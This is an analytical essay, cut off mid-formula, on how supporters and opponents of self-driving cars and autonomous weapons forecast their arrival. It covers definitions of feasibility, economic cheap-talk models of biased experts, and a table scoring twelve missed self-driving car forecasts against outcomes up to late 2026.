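# Advocacy and feasibility forecasts for autonomous systems

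## What does it mean to call an autonomous system feasible?

An autonomous system is a machine that does a job that used to need a person to make decisions from moment to moment, such as driving a car or choosing a gun's targets. Engineers have built such machines for decades, and people have argued for about as long over whether to adopt them. Much of the argument depends on when the machines will arrive. If driverless trucks are two years away, a haulage firm has to plan for them now and a legislature may want a law, but both can wait if the trucks are forty years away.

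Many of the people who supply the dates have a stake in the answer. A supporter is a person or body that gains money or power, or advances a cause, if the technology spreads. An opponent seeks to ban, restrict or slow it. A neutral forecaster has no evident stake in either outcome. The same speaker can have different roles on different questions. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to work for a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons, so it is an opponent on that subject, but it has no obvious stake in when robotaxis will reach a given city. The US Department of Defense has two roles on one subject, because it writes the policy that limits autonomous weapons and is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the timetable two months after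 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

We test the claim that supporters and opponents of an autonomous technology both tend to present it as nearer than it proves to be. Overstating a technology means presenting it as nearer or more capable than it turns out to be, and understating it means presenting it as further off or less capable. Neither word implies lying, so a founder who sincerely expected to ship a product in 2018 and shipped it in 2023 still overstated how near it was.

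### Four stages, and a separate question about quality

"Feasible" can mean at least four things, and years may pass between one and the next.

1. **Parts exist.** The sensors, motors and software each work, but nobody has yet joined them into a machine that does the job.
2. **Demonstration.** The whole machine does the job in conditions its builders chose, often with a person ready to step in.
3. **First real use.** Somebody outside the test programme relies on the machine for its ordinary purpose.
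4. **Use at scale.** The machine is a normal way of getting the job done.

A forecast of "self-driving cars by 2020" can't be judged simply right or wrong, because it doesn't specify a stage of development. The forecaster can cite a demonstration as success and a critic can cite how few self-driving cars are in ordinary traffic as failure, without either misreporting the facts.

The line between demonstration and first real use needs the most care, because builders put on demonstrations partly to persuade. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy directive on autonomy in weapons, provides a usable line. It uses "fielding" to mean making a weapon available for operational use, or placing it in such use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. A prototype counts if troops receive it for operations, but not if it has only been test-fired, however successfully. The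 weapon need not have been used in combat, so a warship's gun can be fielded for years without being fired at an enemy. For vehicles, the equivalent is a service that takes members of the public where they want to go. Use at scale has no comparable official definition, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as a number of cities or a share of all trips.

A performance claim is a claim that a system is safe, lawful or reliable, and it can be false even if the system arrives on schedule. In ordinary speech, people combine performance claims with forecasts of when a system will arrive. "Safe self-driving cars by 2020" contains both a date and a standard of safety, and the cars could arrive by then without being safe. An opponent who argues that no machine can tell a soldier from a civilian is making a performance claim and not a forecast of when armies will buy one, so a purchase would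 not refute the argument.

### What counts as a car that drives itself

The usual vocabulary for road vehicles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard written by an association of engineers. It sorts driving features into six levels according to who does the driving, who takes over when the feature cannot carry on, and whether the feature works only in certain conditions. Those conditions, which SAE International calls the operational design domain, include the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the maker designed the feature.

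| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who takes over in trouble | Where it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Anywhere | Ordinary car, even with emergency braking |
| 1 | Person, with help on steering or speed | Person | Limited conditions | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Person, with help on steering and speed | Person | Limited conditions | Combined lane-centring and cruise control |
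| 3 | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited conditions | Slow freeway traffic |
| 4 | System | System | Limited conditions | Shuttle on a fixed campus route |
| 5 | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could go | Any trip on public roads |

*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, separates Level 2 from Level 3 by whether the person is supposed to be paying attention. If they are, they are still driving. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must respond when alerted. At Level 4 the person can sleep, because the system will bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

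Level 4 covers a very wide range of systems. SAE International points out that people movers and airport shuttles on enclosed courses have operated at this level for many decades. Their task is easy because barriers keep everything else off the track. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer than a Level 4 airport shuttle, despite the lower number. The forecast "Level 4 vehicles by 2020" was therefore already true long before 2020, and a forecaster had to name the roads to make it informative. Even a driverless service, meaning a ride or delivery service with nobody in the driver's seat, can operate commercially every day within one city, perhaps with staff advising the cars remotely, and still be far short of Level 5. SAE International considers it incorrect to call a vehicle confined to a city centre "fully automated".

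The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify the assignment. A higher level does not mean that a feature is closer to being feasible, or that it is better or safer. A prototype with an engineer ready to take the wheel is a Level 4 vehicle if its maker intends the finished product to need no driver. A company can therefore correctly announce a Level 4 car at the demonstration stage.

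SAE International avoids the words "autonomous" and "self-driving". People use "self-driving" both for a car with no driver aboard and for a car whose software handles any part of the driving. Most public forecasts still use these words, so readers have to work out from context which event the forecaster means.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense, which calls a weapon system autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The wording is nearly the same as in the department's first directive on the subject, from 2012. As Human Rights Watch noticed, the 2023 version drops the word "human" before "operator", but the department defines an operator as a person, so the meaning hardly changes.

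What matters in this definition is when human control stops relative to the choice of target.

- In a **semi-autonomous** weapon, a person makes the choice. The machine may do nearly everything else, including tracking, timing the shot and terminal guidance, which is software that steers a missile or drone through the last stretch.
- In an **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon, the machine makes the choice and a person can step in afterwards to stop the attack.
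- In an autonomous weapon **without supervision**, the last human decision comes before the choice, when somebody switches the weapon on or launches it.

The American definition of autonomous weapons includes supervised ones. Some people picture only unsupervised weapons when they hear the term, so they and people who use the American definition will disagree about when the technology arrives.

Even with the definition fixed, some cases are hard to classify. A person may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, and the department accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group but not a model of tank in general. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the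 tanks have scattered, and the drones hunt for them one at a time. It is unclear whether a person chose those targets.

A weapon may also be able to act alone without having permission to. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. The Altius is therefore autonomous in ability but semi-autonomous in practice. A forecast about "autonomous weapons in use" ought to specify whether it is about ability or practice, because a military can let such a weapon attack without an operator's decision by changing its policy, with no new engineering.

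### One gun, several dates

The Phalanx shows how much these choices matter. It is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles. An incoming missile leaves a crew very little time, so the gun handles the whole response itself. *MK 15* (2021), a U.S. Navy fact file, states that Phalanx "automatically detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and performs kill assessment", which means checking whether it destroyed the target. The Navy first installed one in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea, and has kept the gun in production or overhaul ever since.

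Once the crew has activated it, Phalanx can select and fire on a target with no further human decision, so it meets the Pentagon's definition. The Department of Defense evidently had weapons of this type in mind, since its earlier directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), already allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons did not select humans as targets. The current directive exempts such defensive systems from the special senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons. By this definition, autonomous weapons reached first real use in 1980 at the latest, and use at scale not long after.

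*Last line of defense*, a page from the gun's manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations on the newer Block 1B version that let operators track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages it. Some crews may therefore involve a person more closely than the automatic sequence requires. The 1980 date, like the American definition, is based on what the gun can do, not on how every crew has used it.

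The dispute may be about weapons that search for something to attack, rather than guns mounted on ships and aimed at missiles. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, is such a weapon. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's evidence to a British parliamentary committee, describes how the Harpy searches a wide area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes, without needing a link to an operator. By this definition, the date of feasibility is about a decade later, but still more than thirty years ago.

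Other definitions put feasibility in the future. The British government has used one that requires an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. Enemark observes that this seems to cover only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated AI that might emerge later. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise judge that weapons completely beyond human control are largely a conceptual possibility and not a military reality. Evidence on official forecasts is needed to judge whether governments choose definitions like Britain's because they make the weapons seem distant.

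Depending on the definition, it is accurate to say either that autonomous weapons have existed for more than forty years or that they barely exist, and a speaker can pick whichever claim suits the occasion. The American definition may also change, because in a 2026 memorandum the White House told the Pentagon to review and update its directive within 90 days.

### Measuring how wrong a forecast was

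Once a forecast names its event, scoring it is simple subtraction:

forecast error = date the event happened − date forecast

Suppose a carmaker forecasts in 2015 that a driverless taxi service will open in a certain city by 2018, and it opens in 2020. The error is 2020 − 2018 = +2 years. A positive error means the forecast was too early, so the carmaker overstated feasibility. A sceptic who forecast 2025 for the same service has an error of −5 years and understated it. Errors should also be judged relative to how far ahead the forecast was made, since two years is a large miss for an event forecast three years ahead but a small one for an event forecast twenty years ahead.

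A forecast's error is harder to measure when the event has not happened. We know only the minimum error, which is today's date minus the predicted date. If somebody forecast a service for 2020 and there is still none in December 2026, the error is at least six years. Statisticians call such observations censored.

Excluding unresolved forecasts makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. Suppose three forecasts have errors of +1 year, +2 years and at least +6 years, where the third is still unresolved. The average error of the first two is 1.5 years. Including the third at its minimum raises the average to 3 years, and the true average is at least that.

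When an event has not happened, every forecast of it that has come due was too early, whoever made it. A forecast for 2035 cannot yet be shown to be too early or too late. Someone who studies only technologies that have failed to arrive therefore cannot tell whether the speakers' interests affected their forecasts. A fair test also needs events that did happen, including some that came sooner than people expected.

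The choice of event can matter more than all of this arithmetic. A campaigner might have warned in 2015 that militaries would have autonomous weapons in service by 2020. Under the American definition, the Navy had already met that condition 35 years before the warning. Under the British definition, if no weapon in service yet qualifies, the predicted date was at least six years too early.

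## Why might supporters and opponents both say it is near?

Supporters and opponents of an autonomous system can both gain from convincing others that it will arrive soon. If the founder of a driverless-truck company tells investors that the trucks are two years away, they have a reason to buy shares now. A drivers' union might give a legislature the same forecast to persuade it to pass a law restricting the trucks now.

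### What supporters gain

The founder can raise the company's price by forecasting an earlier date. Suppose an investor requires a return of 20% a year. A company that will be worth $100 million in three years is worth about $58 million today. If it needs ten years to reach that value, it is worth about $16 million today. Persuading the investor to expect three years instead of ten more than triples the price, even though the truck is the same. Early dates also help the founder win contracts and recruit engineers. An army is more likely to place a production order for a weapon it can have within a few budgets, and engineers like to join a project that may ship while they are still working on it.

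Sociologists who study how such promises bring in money, staff and political support call their field the sociology of expectations. A new technology depends on promises more than an old one does because it has no record of sales or service. A group of these researchers formed the Expectations Network in 2002. Their *About the network* cites stem cells and nanotechnology as fields that rely heavily on visionary claims, and adds that early hype often proves vastly out of proportion to the results.

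For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy staff about xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, and ran focus groups with members of the public. They asked how hopes for the field had changed, and most of the people they interviewed remembered a time when hopes were higher and doubts fewer. Part of the reason, according to Brown and Michael, is that entrepreneurs gain at once when expectations push up a share price, while investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the later loss. By the time hopes have faded, the entrepreneurs have often moved on to another field, so the threat of losing credibility over a missed date is a weak restraint on them.

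The study covers one area of medicine and relies on people's memories, so it can't be used to measure how many years too early the promises were. It does explain why exaggeration can persist after repeated disappointments. Investment can also sustain exaggeration. Editor Justin Hendrix observed in introducing Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that the trillions invested in AI both require hype and cause it. A company that has raised money by promising an early date needs the next investors to believe in an early date too.

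### What opponents gain

Opponents usually have no shares to sell, but they have to compete with other problems for the attention of donors, journalists and officials. A danger expected in two years will usually get more attention than one expected in thirty.

Timing matters most to people who want a pre-emptive ban, one that takes effect before anybody uses the technology. The case for negotiating now is strongest when the weapon is close but nobody has it yet. Diplomats can leave the treaty to their successors if the weapon is fifty years away, and armies that already rely on it will resist giving it up.

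According to Bareis (2025), in *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race*, member states at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons cannot agree on whether such weapons already exist or are still futuristic fiction. Bareis quotes a Russian complaint from 2018 about "speculative discussions divorced from reality", which the delegates attributed partly to there being no such weapons in operation. A government that wants no treaty can argue that the talks should stop because the weapons are still far off.

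A campaigner for a pre-emptive ban wants the weapon to seem near but not already here. Anyone who concedes that the Phalanx gun has been an autonomous weapon since 1980 has to explain how a ban could still be pre-emptive. Campaigners can avoid this problem by defining the prohibited weapon to exclude existing guns, which keeps its forecast arrival in the near future.

### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

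Some opponents may say that a technology is near because its promoters told them so. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, made this argument in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He calls the practice "criti-hype", criticism that feeds on promoters' hype and adds to it. Such critics accept the promoters' claim that the technology will bring extraordinary change, but call the change terrible instead of wonderful. The public then hears the same claim about the technology's power from a second source, who seems more believable because they have nothing to sell.

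Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, applied the idea to predictions of AI catastrophe. In *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs*, Markelius, Wright and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that calls to slow AI development contribute to the hype, even if the people making them mean well. But they set aside whether the hype exceeds what AI can do. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether a critic is spreading an exaggeration or passing on an accurate forecast. Vinsel's essay has the same gap, since he argues from examples and doesn't score dated forecasts against what happened.

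Critics could lean towards early dates even without borrowing them from promoters. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a 2024 article in which Vinsel complained that many critical scholars prefer to study the latest hyped technology, which few people use and which is not yet hurting anyone, rather than technologies that do harm now. Someone who thinks driverless trucks are forty years away will probably write about something else. The published critics of driverless trucks will therefore tend to be people who expect them soon, even if every critic is sincere and worked out the date alone.

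The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a related complaint fourteen years before Vinsel's first essay, in a debate about nanotechnology (engineering at close to the scale of molecules). In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised both promoters and opponents of technologies for transcending human limits. Both groups used sentences that begin with a possibility and end with a duty, such as "if machines could read thoughts from the brain, then the law must protect the privacy of thoughts". The listener forgets the "if" and starts working out how to respond to something that may never happen.

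In one of Nordmann's examples, the draft minutes of a workshop recorded that brain–computer interfaces could handle 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, up from 2 bits a minute in 2002. The minutes stated that at a similar rate of progress the interfaces might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020, but contained no argument for or against the assumption that progress would continue at that rate. Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where the public and politicians asked whether the trend was real before asking what to do about it.

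Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, argue that ethicists who debate a predicted application make it more credible. They think this is why the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate. The ethicists benefited too, by gaining a market for their work. Within six years of a well-known call for more research on the ethics of nanotechnology, the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Hardly anyone had an incentive to check the predictions or hold people to account for them.

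### The case for warning early

One reply is that a warning has to come early to be useful. Nordmann and Rip cite the editors of a book on nanoethics, who thought that even a remote possibility deserves attention if it would be disruptive enough, because a false alarm does less harm than a lack of preparation. For example, a 5% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $50 million, so it makes sense to spend $10 million to remove the risk, even though the loss would probably never have happened.

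Nordmann and Rip answer that people who attend to a remote danger have less attention left for present ones. They give the example of deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter moods and personalities. Ethicists mostly overlooked it while they discussed machines that read minds. This shows that early warnings can draw attention away from present problems, but the warnings may still be worthwhile, and critics of speculation can misjudge which futures are remote. Nordmann's examples of an incredible future included human-level AI by 2050, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked people to consider and that no longer looks incredible in 2026.

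Grunwald, who also writes on the philosophy of technology, takes the middle position that speculation about future technologies is legitimate as long as people are clear about what sort of knowledge it represents. This condition helps to separate an early warning from an overstatement. "There is a 5% chance of this within ten years" may be true and enough to justify a treaty. The value of warning early justifies that statement but not "This will be here within ten years," which will get more attention and, if the first statement is right, has a 95% chance of being wrong.

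When a warning succeeds, the forecast behind it becomes hard to check. Suppose a campaigner forecasts that armies will use a certain weapon by 2030 unless states ban it, and states do ban it. If no army has the weapon in 2030, that doesn't show that the forecast date was too early.

### What a listener can learn from one interested expert

Listeners who know that an expert has a stake can try to allow for it, but the expert can anticipate that they will. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this problem with a model in which an expert who knows more than the listener sends a message, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. The message affects them only through that decision, and the listener can't check it, which economists call cheap talk.

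Suppose the truth about how near a technology is lies on a scale from 0 (very remote) to 1 (about to arrive), with every point equally likely. The expert knows the truth. The listener wants to estimate it exactly, but the expert wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too high. Each has a loss equal to the square of the distance between the listener's estimate and the one they want. The expert could be a supporter or an opponent, since only the wish for a higher estimate matters.

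The listener can't solve the problem by subtracting 0.1 from the expert's number. An expert who expects the subtraction will add 0.2, a listener who expects that will subtract 0.2, and neither has a reason to stop there. Exact numbers therefore become useless. Sobel and Crawford showed that the expert in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

With a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither person can gain by changing only their own. The expert sends "far" when the truth is below 0.3 and "near" when it is above 0.3. A listener who hears "far" knows the truth is between 0 and 0.3, so the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.15. After "near", the best estimate is 0.65, the midpoint between 0.3 and 1.

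The cut falls at 0.3 because that is where the expert is indifferent between the two messages. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the expert wants an estimate of 0.4. "Far" produces 0.15, which is 0.25 too low, and "near" produces 0.65, which is 0.25 too high. If the truth is 0.2, the expert wants 0.3. "Far" misses that by 0.15 and "near" by 0.35, so the expert admits that the technology is far off. If the truth is 0.35, the expert wants 0.45 and does better with "near". In general, the estimate that the expert wants at a cut *c* must lie halfway between the two estimates on offer:

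c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

The only solution is c = 0.3.

A third message isn't possible. For the expert to be indifferent at every cut, each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which here is 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if *x* is zero. Lecture notes from Columbia University give the general theorem that every game of this kind has a maximum number of intervals, and that an equilibrium exists for every number from one up to that maximum. With only one interval, the listener learns nothing from the message. In this example, that is the only equilibrium once the bias reaches 0.25.

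"Near" is the less informative of the two words, because it covers seven-tenths of the scale. A wary listener, who knows all this, makes estimates that are right on average but imprecise. They miss the truth by a mean of 0.145, compared with 0.25 for someone who hears nothing. A literal listener believes any number the expert gives, so the expert adds 0.1 and the listener's estimate is 0.1 too high almost every time. With a bias this small, the literal listener gets closer to the truth than the wary one. But the literal listener's errors all go in the direction the expert wanted, and a more biased expert could push them further without the listener noticing.

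Real people seem to be somewhat more honest than the people in the model. In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, players' messages became less informative as their interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but they were still more informative than predicted. Public forecasts also differ from the model because anyone can check a dated forecast once the date has passed, so the speaker may suffer for a bad one, and because founders and campaigners often don't know the truth themselves.

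### Why a second expert may not help

A listener who distrusts one expert may want to consult another. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) analysed a decision maker who hears from two experts in turn. They found that consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, one statement from each can't bring out the whole truth, though an extended debate in which they can rebut each other may.

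The direction of an expert's bias matters. As a rough example, suppose the truth is 0.5 and the first expert wants the listener to believe 0.6. A second expert who wants the listener to believe 0.4 has a reason to expose the inflated claim, but one who also wants 0.6 has a reason to support it.

Supporters and opponents of a technology disagree about whether to adopt it, but they may be biased in the same direction about when it will arrive, since both want the listener to lean towards "soon". A legislator who hears from both the truck maker and the drivers' union that driverless trucks are two years away may find this convincing, because the two agree on so little else. In Krishna and Morgan's model, however, the legislator gains nothing by hearing both. The maker would be better paired with somebody who gains if the trucks seem distant, such as a railway company raising money for a freight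 line.

### Four hypotheses

The incentives show why people might say "soon", but not whether they do or whether they are wrong. At least four hypotheses are worth testing, and they predict different patterns of forecast error. As before, a positive error means the forecast was too early.

| Hypothesis | Supporters' errors | Opponents' errors | Neutral forecasters' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides overstate | Positive | Positive | Closer to zero |
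| Opponents' errors depend on what they fear | Positive | Positive if they fear success, negative if they fear failure | Closer to zero |
| Speakers adjust to the audience | Differ between audiences | Differ between audiences | Same for every audience |
| Ordinary optimism | Positive | Positive | As positive as the others |

The second hypothesis accounts for people's different reasons for opposing a technology. A drivers' union that expects self-driving trucks to replace its members fears that the technology will succeed, while a safety campaigner who expects the trucks to crash fears that it will fail. So does a bus company that expects the city to cut its routes in favour of robotaxis that never come. Opponents who fear failure gain by saying that the technology isn't ready. They may be right, so their late forecasts are evidence of bias only if the machines arrive sooner than they predicted.

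On the third hypothesis, one maker might give investors an early date and regulators a late one. Brown and Michael found something similar in biomedicine, where researchers who voiced doubts in private often made forceful promises in public. They concluded that expressions of expectation and uncertainty vary with the audience. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, extended Sobel and Crawford's model to several listeners. In this model, suppose the maker wants investors' estimates to be 0.1 too high and regulators' estimates to be 0.1 too low, and cares equally about both. If the maker meets each group privately, each can learn at most which of two intervals the truth lies in. If both groups hear the same public statement, the two biases cancel out and the maker can do no better than tell the truth. The best evidence for this hypothesis would therefore be statements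 that one speaker made to different audiences at about the same time.

Ordinary optimism could also explain why both sides predict early dates, even if neither is being strategic. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, and critics who rely on the engineers' dates will repeat their mistakes. Supporters and opponents would then both be too early, just as they would if their interests were the cause. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations only by examining the errors of neutral forecasters.

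## Did self-driving cars arrive when their makers said they would?

In the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies made many public predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive. Nearly all of the predicted dates have passed, and most were too early. Driverless taxis arrived one to three years after the dates that two of Google's leaders had suggested, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere its owner could.

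### Twelve forecasts and their outcomes

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. In September 2012, at the signing of a California law on self-driving cars, co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to experience one within five years. Chris Urmson, who led the project, said in a March 2015 TED talk that his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen.

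Carmakers gave dates too. Nissan announced in August 2013 that it would have several commercially viable autonomous models by 2020. Ford promised in August 2016 to put a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals into service in 2021. General Motors (GM) told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019.

In 2021, Gizmodo Australia listed several more forecasts. John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that most Lyft trips would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. Wang Jin of the Chinese technology company Baidu said in 2015 that Baidu would be selling driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020. In 2017, Honda expected that by 2020 it would have on the market a Level 3 car, which may prompt the driver to take over.

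Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made the most forecasts. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* quotes three of them, from January 2016, later in 2016 and July 2025. In April 2019 Musk also told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

In the table, a deadline such as "2020" means the last day of that year, which favours the forecaster. If the event hasn't happened, the error shown is the minimum as of December 2026, rounded down to the nearest half-year.

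| Speaker and date | Event promised | Deadline | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience a self-driving car | September 2017 | Public driverless rides in Phoenix, October 2020 | +3 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several commercially viable autonomous models | 2020 | No model that drives unsupervised | At least +5.5 |
| Urmson, Google, 2015 | A teenager has no need of a driving licence | September 2019 | Public driverless rides in Phoenix, October 2020 | +1 |
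| Wang, Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Not on sale | At least +5.5 |
| Musk, Tesla, January 2016 | Owners can summon a car from across the country | January 2018 | Not available | At least +8.5 |
| Ford, 2016 | Taxi with no steering wheel or pedals in service | 2021 | Never launched | At least +4.5 |
| Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft trips in fully autonomous cars | September 2021 | Not reached | At least +5 |
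| Musk, Tesla, 2016 | Coast-to-coast drive, including automatic charging | 2017 | Not done with automatic charging | At least +8.5 |
| Honda, 2017 | Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | Available from March 2021 | +0.2 |
| GM, 2017 | Driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | Paid rides in San Francisco, June 2022; abandoned 2024 | +2.5 |
| Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Not reached | At least +5.5 |
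| Musk, Tesla, July 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for half the US population | 2025 | Not reached | At least +0.5 |

All twelve forecasts were too early. The four that came true were early by an average of 1.7 years. The other eight have not come true, and counting each at its minimum error raises the average for all twelve to 4.2 years. Musk made a third of the forecasts, but the average without his is still at least 3.4 years.

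These figures probably exaggerate the typical error, because journalists collect bad forecasts more eagerly than good ones. The list is strong evidence that leading companies often overstated how near the technology was, but we can't use it to estimate how often. Some forecasts have been too cautious. Waymo planned to double its service from five major cities to ten during 2026 and has passed that target. That was a much easier forecast than Brin's, since Waymo already had a working service to extend to new cities.

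Several of the scores also depend on how generously one reads the promise. Brin spoke of people "experiencing" the cars, and he was on time if that includes the rides Waymo began giving Phoenix families in April 2017 with an employee at the wheel. Nissan could cite a feature it launched in Japan in 2019 that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, though they still had to watch the road. Urmson expressed a commitment rather than a clear forecast, and his score of +1 is generous because the Phoenix service did not help a teenager who lived anywhere else.

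The cross-country drive Musk forecast may already have happened, except that people plugged in the car to charge it. A reader's comment reprinted by CleanTechnica puts such a trip about nine years after the forecast. Even if that trip counts, it was a demonstration. The promised product would let owners summon their cars from the other side of the country, which Tesla's customers still can't do.

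Honda came closest, missing its date by less than three months. A modest promise is easier to keep on time, and Honda had promised only a system that would take over driving in slow expressway traffic. It released just 100 of the cars, for lease in Japan.

### The services in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead of its American competitors. In November it was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) counts 15 cities, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas. The difference may come from how each counts places where the service is new. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, for example, Waymo carried riders for part of the year before it let anyone with the app hail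 a car, which it announced on October 14 (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

Waymo's fleet is concentrated in a few cities. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in some of the newer cities (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In California, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in September, up 50% in a year, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo is therefore well past first real use. It has arguably reached use at scale too, if that means being a normal way to get across San Francisco, but not if it means being a normal way to get around the United States.

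Amazon's Zoox is a distant second. In mid-2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that its San Francisco service area was growing but much smaller than Waymo's, and that the service was "still not really available to the public". Tesla was further behind. According to Brooks, all its taxis had a person sitting in them or following in a chase car. A taxi with a chase car has nobody in the driver's seat, but the company still pays for a driver. By that description, Tesla's service was somewhere between a demonstration and first real use.

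Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, found a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police.

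The second figure depended partly on the researchers' judgement. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers decided case by case which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. The results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The mileage came from Waymo, which provides it voluntarily. Other companies don't provide theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

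Waymo has had trouble on freeways despite its good averages. It first offered freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, after the period that IIHS studied, and paused them in May 2026 because cars had driven into closed construction zones. Its recall report to federal regulators in June described more than a dozen such incursions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

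California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including those outside California. It says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company still carries passengers on city streets and tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The department wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no date for a decision.

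Scoring a forecast by the first day of service ignores later interruptions like this pause. A forecast of driverless freeway rides in California by the end of 2025 would have an error of zero, although Waymo has had to stop the rides twice since then. GM's taxis are a more extreme case. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) recounts that one of them dragged a person who had just been hit by another car. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it for good in December 2024.

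### From a demonstration to a service

In October 2015 Google let Steve Mahan, who is blind, ride alone on public roads in Austin in a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo took five more years to open a driverless service to the public anywhere, and it began a limited service in Austin only in 2024.

Developers spent much of that time on **rare events**. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles. About 98% of 20-mile demonstrations would go without one, so the car would look finished to a passenger, a journalist or an investor. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that error rate they would have made about 33,000 serious mistakes.

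Proving that mistakes are rare is slow as well. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, the probability of its covering *m* miles without a death would be

P = e^(−m / 100,000,000)

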